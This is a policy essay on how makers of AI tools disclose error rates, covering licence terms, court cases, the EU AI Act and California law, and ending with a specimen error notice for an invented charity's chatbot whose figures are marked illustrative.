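Explicit disclaimers have disappeared for some models and prompts, but other studies still find them at high rates. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, while Sharma and colleagues found them in only 1–2% of late-2024 OpenAI models' answers about chest X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain,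 ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included health disclaimers in all their answers to text questions but in none of their answers about images.

Whether the loss of disclaimers matters to readers depends on what the disclaimers told them. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no link between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and harmful advice across ten invented cases, so a patient could not have used the disclaimers to tell which answers were dangerous.

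## What licences, courts and laws require tool makers to disclose

Few of the rules on AI tools require companies to tell users how often their tools' answers are wrong. Many have easier requirements, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI. A rule that applies to a model's developer also may not apply to the company that builds a tool on the model, or vice versa. If a firm builds a homework helper on Llama, for example, Meta is the developer and the firm is the tool maker.

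### Meta's conditions for using Llama

Anyone who uses Llama must accept Meta's rules for its use. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* all require users to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers of your AI system". The phrase "your AI system" means that the duty falls on the tool maker and covers the finished tool, not the bare model.

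None of the three policies defines "dangers". The word could be read narrowly to mean only physical dangers, because another part of each policy bans activities that present "a risk of death or bodily harm". It could also be read more broadly to include losing money or a court case. Both readings cover a medicines tool whose maker knows it sometimes gives the wrong dose, but a quiz app that gets film dates wrong doesn't easily fit either. A known error rate therefore probably counts as a danger only where acting on an error could harm someone.

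The word "known" gives tool makers a reason not to test. A company that tests its tool and finds that 20% of answers are wrong has something to disclose, but it can claim ignorance if it never tests. Published research weakens that excuse. Dahl and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model gave false answers to 88% of their legal questions, so the maker of a legal tool built on that model could hardly claim to know of no problem.

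The word "appropriately" leaves most practical questions open. A tool maker could argue that a line in its terms of service is enough, or that it need not give a number. The clause also requires disclosure only to end users, so if a doctor uses the tool, it does not require anyone to tell the patient.

A separate clause in all three policies forbids presenting Llama's output as human-generated, but a tool maker could comply with it without mentioning errors.

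Meta would have trouble enforcing either clause. Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and explains that developers who release their models' weights have few ways to monitor how others use them. These licences also rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects models at all. Cloud companies that host other developers' models could help enforce these policies, but Klyman found little evidence that they had used the available filters to do so.

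Klyman reports, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that only three of ten leading developers studied in 2023 disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Klyman still expects most companies to comply, because breaking a licence is a legal risk. The Llama licences also require users to protect Meta against third-party claims that arise from their use of the model, so if someone sued Meta over a Llama tool's false answer, the tool maker could have to pay.

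### OpenAI's conditions for GPT-3.5 and later models

OpenAI's rules for tool makers were more explicit in the GPT-3.5 period. Its March 2023 usage policies required consumer tools for medicine, finance, law and news to carry a disclaimer that they used AI and that the AI had potential limitations.

The policies later narrowed this requirement. From January 2024, they required tools giving tailored legal, medical or financial advice to disclose AI's limitations and have a qualified professional review the advice. An October 2025 revision required appropriate involvement of a licensed professional in such advice and dropped the reference to disclosure.

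Over the same period, OpenAI's terms of use became stricter. The March 2023 terms said users "should" evaluate the accuracy of output, and the version in force from January 2024 said they "must". Terms like these warn whoever reads them, but they also shift responsibility for catching errors from the company to the user.

### Warnings as a defence: Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link and had no information about the relevant period, according to AEI, a think tank. After further requests, it produced a summary that included the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from the foundation. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the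 claim was untrue and never published it, the ABA Journal reports. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. Goldman quotes the order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The court held that a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could invent things, had seen repeated disclaimers and had just read that it could not open the document. The court decided that a reasonable reader in that position would not have believed the summary without checking it.

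The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the model would make things up. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The court pointed to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and to warn users about them. The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of how a reader would understand the summary.

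Walters had objected to this defence in advance, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). The objection has some force, because a false statement often harms someone other than the person who read the warning. If Riehl had believed the summary and repeated it, the disclaimer on his screen would not have protected Walters.

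The ruling is a weak guide to other cases, mainly because the only person who read the chatbot's output was a sceptical journalist with links to the foundation, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. A court would face a much harder question if a plaintiff had lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

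Goldman thinks the case was so poor that it offers only limited lessons. He is also concerned that the court judged OpenAI's care partly by what was normal in the industry. OpenAI is large enough to set that standard, while a small firm that builds a tool on Llama may be unable to afford the same precautions.

### Responsibility for a false answer: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site wrongly stated that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

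Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the refund on time, but Air Canada refused. An employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt $812.02 in Canadian dollars, consisting of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

To succeed in the claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

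Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal answered that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another, and should not have to check one against the other. This reasoning matters for tools that look up documents, many of which link to a source beside each answer, because Air Canada was held liable even though it had linked to the correct page.

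The decision does not settle whether a warning would have helped the airline, because it mentions no notice that the chatbot could make mistakes. Such a notice could have made Moffatt's reliance look less reasonable, though the tribunal's view of double-checking suggests that a vague one might not have been enough. The airline also tried to rely on contract terms it never produced, and better evidence might have changed the result.

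The case may not involve a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This made no difference to the ruling, since the airline was responsible for the chatbot's words whatever produced them. But the ruling carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

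Walters and Moffatt are consistent because their facts differ. Riehl had received several warnings, doubted the answer and suffered no loss. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the answer and lost money by relying on it. Neither ruling ordered a company to display a warning, but they affect disclosure indirectly by showing when a warning, or the lack of one, may affect a company's liability for a wrong answer.

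### Advertised error rates: the Pieces settlement

A company that chooses to publish an error rate takes on a different risk. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes, and at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that the company advertised rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

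After an investigation, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, in breach of the state's law on deceptive trade practices. He announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim.

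The definition matters because a rate of 1 in 100,000 could describe very different products. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would be extremely rare, but if each summary contains 50 statements, one per 100,000 statements would affect one summary in 2,000. Neither rate would include errors the company classed as less than severe, and a hospital could not tell from the advertisement how many of those to expect.

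Some duties apply even if Pieces never advertises a rate again. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company must give customers documents that describe the product's intended uses and its "known or reasonably knowable" limitations and risks. This is stricter than Llama's clause about "known dangers", because a company cannot avoid it by not testing its product. But the customers are hospitals, so the agreement does not require Pieces to tell patients anything.

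Pieces settled without any finding that the rates were false. The company denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which the company said did not mention safety. It also pointed out that the industry had no common way to classify the severity of such errors. Pieces paid no penalty. The agreement lasts five years and binds only Pieces.

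Other companies could still face similar claims under ordinary consumer law. Law360 cites a Massachusetts advisory from April 2024, which warned that misrepresenting an AI system's reliability could violate the state's consumer protection act. It also cites US Federal Trade Commission guidance that a company cannot simply blame the developer when an AI product goes wrong. A firm that repeated a flattering Llama benchmark in its advertising would therefore be unwise to use Meta's earlier publication of it as a defence. However, these rules penalise misleading claims, and a company that publishes no error rate has not made one.

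### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides disclosure duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. A model's provider is its developer, such as Meta. A system's provider is the company that sells a tool under its own name, even if someone else built it. A deployer is an organisation that uses the tool in its work. If a firm sells schools a tutoring tool built on Llama, the firm is the system's provider and each school is a deployer. The Act also covers firms based elsewhere if people use their tool's output in the EU.

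The European Commission publishes the current text of *Article 13*, *Article 50* and *Article 53*, which contain the main duties.

| Article | Who must disclose | To whom | What | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Accuracy, how it was measured and what may affect it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 50(1) | Provider of a system that talks to people | Users | That they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
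| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates content | Anyone with software to detect it | A machine-readable mark that AI made the content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for older systems) |
| 50(4) | Deployer | The public | That AI made a deepfake, or a published text on a matter of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on it; authorities on request | What the model can and cannot do | 2 August 2025 (special rules for older models) |

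Of the articles in the table, only Article 13 requires anyone to state a level of accuracy. *Article 15.3* repeats the requirement, but neither rule applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law took effect six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules.

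Even then, the two rules will cover only high-risk systems, which would normally include software that screens job applicants but not a shop's chatbot. The accuracy figures go to the deployer in the instructions for use. An employer would learn how often the screening software errs, but Article 13 does not require the employer to tell applicants.

Article 50 applies to far more tools but does not address accuracy. Providers must tell users that they are interacting with an AI by the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* suggests that the notice will help people "calibrate their trust in the content". The notice might make some users more careful, but they cannot learn from it how much trust is justified, because it is the same whether the tool is right 99% of the time or half the time. Fines can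 reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The duty to label published text has an exception that relates more closely to accuracy, because it lets a check for errors replace the label. A publisher need not disclose that AI wrote an article if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

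Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's developer to give tool makers that plan to build on the model enough information for "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations, subject to trade secrets. The article does not specifically require an error rate. The developer has to share its own evaluation results only with the authorities, and only if they ask. A tool maker that fine-tunes the model becomes responsible for this documentation only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but it still has its own duties as the provider of a system.

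Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply for every version up to Llama 4, because those models were on the market before 2 August 2025. Article 53 also exempts most free and open-source models from the documentation duties. Llama may not qualify, because its licence restricts how people can use it, and Klyman notes that truly open-source models cannot have such restrictions. If that is right, Meta must give tool makers documentation partly because of the same policy that tells them to disclose dangers.

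Under the licence, Meta does not grant companies based mainly in the EU rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. People in the EU may still use products that contain these models.

### Saying that AI wrote a text and saying that it may be wrong

Some American states have their own notice laws. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law exempts messages about appointments or bills, and any that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed.

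The duty falls on the clinic, not on the developer of the model or the company that sold the tool. Like Article 50, it concerns where the message came from. It also requires the clinic to give a human contact, which is more useful but only helps patients who already suspect a mistake.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take a tablet three times a day when it was prescribed once a day. The clinic could satisfy the California law by displaying "AI generated this message" with its phone number, but this wouldn't give the patient any particular reason to question the dose. The warning "This message may contain errors, so check every dose against the label" could prevent the overdose, but using it alone would break the law because it does not mention AI.

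## What a notice about possible errors should contain

The law mostly lets tool makers decide what to tell users about errors, and many write only a sentence or two. That is rarely enough for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. Users would benefit from knowing how often such answers are wrong, what the errors look like and how to find them.

### Five notices in use

ChatGPT shows the same warning whatever the question. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes it as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Meta AI's website had a similar warning when the assistant ran on Llama 3. eSafety's *Meta AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, quotes it as saying that messages "may be inaccurate or inappropriate". Both warnings are true, but they apply equally to every answer, so they don't help users decide which answers to doubt.

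Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, has a longer notice, *What should I be cautious of*. It lists factual inaccuracies, awkward phrasing and irrelevant information, and warns that most factual errors will be subtle. The list leaves out reasoning errors, although a tool that answers questions about a paper could report the results correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

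commercetools' *AI Content Generation Disclaimer* comes from a company that sells software for online shops. It advises users to review code suggestions before deploying them, which is sensible advice for a programmer, and disclaims liability for any losses.

The fifth notice, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), is from the British government and covers its chatbot, which answers questions using guidance from the GOV.UK website. The notice explains what a hallucination is and points users to the links that come with each answer.

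| | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Semantic Scholar | commercetools | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | No | No | Gemini, where used | Same model as Claude, no version |
| Kinds of error | "Mistakes" | Inaccurate or inappropriate messages | Factual errors, awkward phrasing, irrelevance | Hallucinations and confabulations | False information, stated confidently |
| Error rate | No | No | No | No | No |
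| Weak areas | No | No | No | No | Chats that still contain an old topic |
| Documents consulted | No | No | No | No | GOV.UK guidance only |
| How to check | No method | No | No method | Review code before use | Follow the links |
| How to report an error | No | No | No | General contact | No |
| Last revised | No | No | No | No | 20 March 2026 |

None of the five gives an error rate or separates factual errors from reasoning errors. OpenAI also has a fuller page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which warns of wrong dates, invented studies and overconfident answers, and recommends checking quotations and data. It also gives no error rate or model version. It shows only how many days ago it was updated, so readers can't date a saved copy from that line.

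### The model, its version and the date

A notice should name the exact version of the model, because test results apply only to the version tested. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had very different error rates. Few users will look up a version number, but a journalist or researcher could use it to find published test results.

The British government publishes which model version GOV.UK Chat uses, but not in the notice for users. *GOV.UK Chat*, a technical record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists the 14 May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.

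The same record shows why a notice also needs a date. In June 2026 it still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which the government would withdraw access, even though anyone with the GOV.UK app could use the tool by then. The record's only publication date is 7 October 2025, so a careful reader could see that it was old but could not tell whether the tool still ran on the same model.

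The case for naming the version and date rests on this kind of reasoning, not on experiments with readers.

### Two kinds of error, two kinds of check

A notice should name factual and reasoning errors separately because users find them in different ways. Two wrong answers from GOV.UK Chat illustrate the difference. Both come from a small test that LITRG, a British group that publishes tax guidance, describes in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

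One question was whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The tool answered that no tax would be due. Tax rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. The tool's answer is a factual error, which a user could find by looking up the rule.

The other question came from a person with a £33,000 pension who asked whether they had to give back a heating payment. The tool said no. The threshold for repayment is £35,000, but it applies to a person's total taxable income, and the question mentioned only the pension. A user who looked up the threshold would find the right figure and might still miss the error, which is the step from "my pension is below £35,000" to "I don't have to repay". The tool then suggested checking total income against the threshold, but a user who stopped at the first sentence would have missed that.

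A notice should direct users to a source for checking facts. It should also tell them to check conclusions by making sure each step follows and redoing any arithmetic.

Some evidence suggests that people can use faulty steps in an explanation as a warning. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. But the experiment did not test a notice with advice to look for inconsistencies, and a wrong explanation can still be consistent.

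### A rate that readers can interpret

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. They showed respondents sample explanations of AI's limits and asked what else they wanted to know. Some asked how often AI is wrong, and one asked which categories were more reliable.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a Government Digital Service blog post by the team that built the tool, reports 90% accuracy across all topics, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers counted as inaccurate dealt with only part of the question, so the other 10% are not all false.

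The post also reports that the tool answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If this figure and the 90% accuracy figure describe the same version, the 90% is probably a share of the answers given. Out of 100 such questions, about 79 would then get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 no answer. A notice could print those three numbers.

The notice should also define what the test measured. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists separate criteria for whether an answer follows the retrieved pages, is factually correct and includes all the necessary details, so an answer can meet the first two and fail the third.

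The number of test questions matters as well. If a tool gets a share p of n randomly chosen questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an error rate of 12%, that is about 3 percentage points with 400 questions and 9 with 50.

A published rate may not apply to other questions. LITRG found that GOV.UK Chat seemed less accurate on tax than its 90% accuracy across all topics, though LITRG gave no figure and its sample was much smaller. The rate of invented references varies even more. Shao (2025) cites a study in *New sources of inaccuracy?* in which ChatGPT invented 0.6% of its references on topics with a broad scientific consensus. The rate for ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines was 7.1%, though the model versions may also have differed.

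The objection is a good reason to describe the test and give separate figures for the main subjects, but a weaker reason to publish nothing. Even if an error rate measured on questions from a tool's users is off by several percentage points for a particular subject, readers can still use it to tell a tool that is wrong once in 100 answers from one that is wrong once in five.

Stating an accuracy rate could also do harm, because readers told that a tool is 90% accurate might stop checking its answers and so accept more wrong ones. Tool makers should test for this before displaying the figure prominently.

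### Weak areas and the documents behind an answer

Keenious, a tool for finding research papers, publishes a more specific notice than any of the five above. The notice names the tool's model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and explains that hallucinations are more likely with very large documents and in conversations that are very long or involve many links and searches. It gives no error rate, but a user can act on it by starting a new conversation.

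Naming weak areas has better evidence behind it than most of the notice's other contents, because it helped people catch errors in an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

A less encouraging result comes from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), in which 669 people worked with AI-written versions of their own opinions. Some saw pop-up warnings about particular distortions, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge the warning twice, but it had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. This may be because they liked the AI's version, so the result may not apply to factual errors, such as a wrong tax threshold, which people are less likely to want.

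A notice should also state whether the tool looked up documents, and which ones. Sources can make people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but a trusted source can also falsely reassure them. Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that when the team tested early versions, some users thought answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would be able to spot any inaccuracy.

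The notice needs to explain that a tool can misreport a good source. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* does this well by warning that ChatGPT may misunderstand a source, mix details from different places, misquote, or fill gaps with something plausible. If a tool runs a search for only some questions, as ChatGPT does, each answer should show whether it ran one.

### Checking, reporting and blame

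Many people already check AI answers, or believe they do. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable reply about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 25% described comparing the answer with other sources. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, which would miss subtle errors.

Respondents also marked words in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. They liked reminders to double-check results and disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know how to check the results. The researchers therefore advise companies to replace vague, repeated warnings with specific instructions.

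That advice is sensible, but the survey measured what people liked, not what helped them. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a general notice of the kind survey respondents disliked made readers slightly better at recognising false answers. Kelley and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, also recommend telling users that AI is improving, because respondents liked phrases such as "constantly improving". Such phrases don't help users with the answer in front of them and could make them less careful.

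Another objection to telling users to check answers is that it shifts the blame to them. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the tool's terms and conditions, tells users "You are responsible for checking the accuracy" of its answers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found similar language in AI companies' terms, including Anthropic's, which say that use of its services is "solely at your own risk". One of the survey's respondents complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

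The objection is right about notices that only shift the duty to check onto the user. It is weaker if the notice also commits the tool maker to duties such as testing the tool, reading error reports and correcting the errors it finds. Asking users to check is also fair only if they have a practical way to do it. Where they don't, the tool should decline to answer or refer them to a person. A notice also doesn't settle who is liable. Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even though the answer linked to the correct policy.

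Most notices don't include a way to report errors. Meta includes one in its notice for businesses' AI chats, where customers can type a command to give feedback on accuracy. Meta says it may use the feedback to improve its AI, but it does not promise a reply. Someone who has already acted on a wrong answer needs a correction, so a better notice would state who reads the reports and how soon they respond.

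### Where to put the notice

The GOV.UK Chat team first put a short warning on the start page and then gave it a page of its own, but neither was effective enough. The team then moved the warning into the chat as a series of timed messages, after which users chose between "I understand" and "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be inaccurate. This was a much higher share than before, although the team had also changed how it asked the question. The result shows that people understood the warning, but not that they would catch an error.

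The team later cut the introduction to three short screens, one of which covers mistakes and how to check for them (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

This experience supports the common objection that nobody reads long notices, and a notice with all the contents above would be too long to put beside every answer. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, many respondents needed nothing beyond the sample explanations, but many others asked for more. A tool can serve both groups with a short line beside each answer that links to a full page.

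A mark beside a doubtful claim could do more than a notice that appears everywhere. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when error rates are particularly high, since people learn to ignore constant warnings, but they did not test this. Their own highlighting of uncertain words had little effect, so it matters how a tool decides which claims to mark. It would be better to mark a claim when the tool gives conflicting answers to the same question, or has tested badly on the subject, than when a single word has a low probability.

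The most detailed information belongs in a separate document. The best-known kind is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for reporting details about a model, including how it was tested. *EvalCards* (2025) reviews model cards and similar documents and recommends keeping evidence about a model apart from the properties of the service around it. For the same reason, a company building a tool on Llama can link to Meta's documentation but still needs test results for its own product.

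A long document is not necessarily a good one. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 reports on AI evaluations and found that eight discussed their limitations comprehensively, ten did so minimally and two not at all. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that a complete set of documents shows only that a developer filled in the fields, not that the tests were rigorous.

### A specimen notice

Suppose that Ashcombe, an invented housing charity, runs a chatbot called Tenancy Helper on a Llama model. Beside every answer it shows this line, with a link to the full notice:

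> AI wrote this answer and may have made mistakes. Open the guide below to check it, and count any notice period yourself.

For each question, the software also has the model answer several times. If the answers conflict, a second line appears:

> The model gave conflicting answers to this question. Please ask an adviser.

The full notice reads:

> This notice about possible errors in Tenancy Helper was last revised on 2 March 2026, and all its figures are illustrative. Tenancy Helper runs Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model made by Meta. Before answering, it searches Ashcombe's 240 guides to renting, and it lists the ones it used below each answer, but it can misread them. It cannot see your tenancy agreement. Some answers contain false statements, so you can check a fact by finding the sentence that supports it in the guide. Other answers start from true facts but reach the wrong conclusion,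 which you can catch by checking that each step follows from the one before and redoing any sums or dates. In February 2026, Ashcombe's advisers marked the tool's responses to 400 questions chosen at random from those renters had sent in. It answered 300 correctly and 48 wrongly, and gave no answer to 52, so it was wrong on 12% of all questions, or 14% of those it answered. Advisers marked an answer wrong if it contained a false statement or a faulty step, or left out something the renter needed. The tool did worst on notice periods, answering 15 of 60 questions wrongly. Your own question may be easier or harder than the ones in the test. Ashcombe recommends speaking to an adviser before you stop paying rent or leave your home. If you think an answer is wrong, you can press "Report" below it, and an adviser will reply within three working days. Ashcombe takes responsibility for what Tenancy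 Helper tells you.

A company's lawyers might strike out the last sentence, but it answers the objection about blame more directly than anything else in the notice.

Nobody has tested this notice on readers. Ashcombe could test it by showing renters a mix of right and wrong answers, giving half the renters the full notice and the rest only the short line, and comparing how well each group told right answers from wrong ones.

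### The same notice after a change of model

In November 2026, Ashcombe replaces Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B and changes nothing else. The advisers repeat the test with the same 400 questions. The new figures are also illustrative.

| Statement | March 2026 | November 2026 | What makes it expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Any change of model |
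| Test results | 300 right, 48 wrong, 52 unanswered | 320 right, 64 wrong, 16 unanswered | A change to the model, instructions, search or guides |
| Error rate | 12% of questions, 14% of answers | 16% of questions, 17% of answers | The same changes |
| Weakest subject | Notice periods, 15 of 60 wrong | Deposits, 17 of 50 wrong | The same changes |
| Line beside each answer | "count any notice period yourself" | "check any deposit rule in the guide" | A new weakest subject |
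| Documents | 240 guides | No change | A change to the guides or the search |
| How to check an answer | Open the guide, follow the steps | No change | A change to how the tool shows its sources |
| How to report an error | Reply within three working days | No change | A change in staffing |
| Last revised | 2 March 2026 | 16 November 2026 | Every revision |

When a tool switches models, most of the notice's statements about checking and reporting remain true, but nearly all of its statements about accuracy are immediately out of date. If Ashcombe had updated only the model's name, the notice would still have listed a 12% error rate for a tool that was now wrong 16% of the time, and it would have directed users to the wrong weakness.

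Ideally, Ashcombe would run the test before switching models. Keenious checks each release against a set of known problem cases and does not ship one that does worse. That rule would not settle whether Ashcombe should switch, because the new model gives 20 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones. The old model may be better for renters who could lose their homes over a wrong answer.

If Ashcombe has to switch before it can test, it should remove the old figures at once and put this in their place:

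> Ashcombe changed the model on 2 November 2026 and has not finished testing the new one. Its error rate is unknown.
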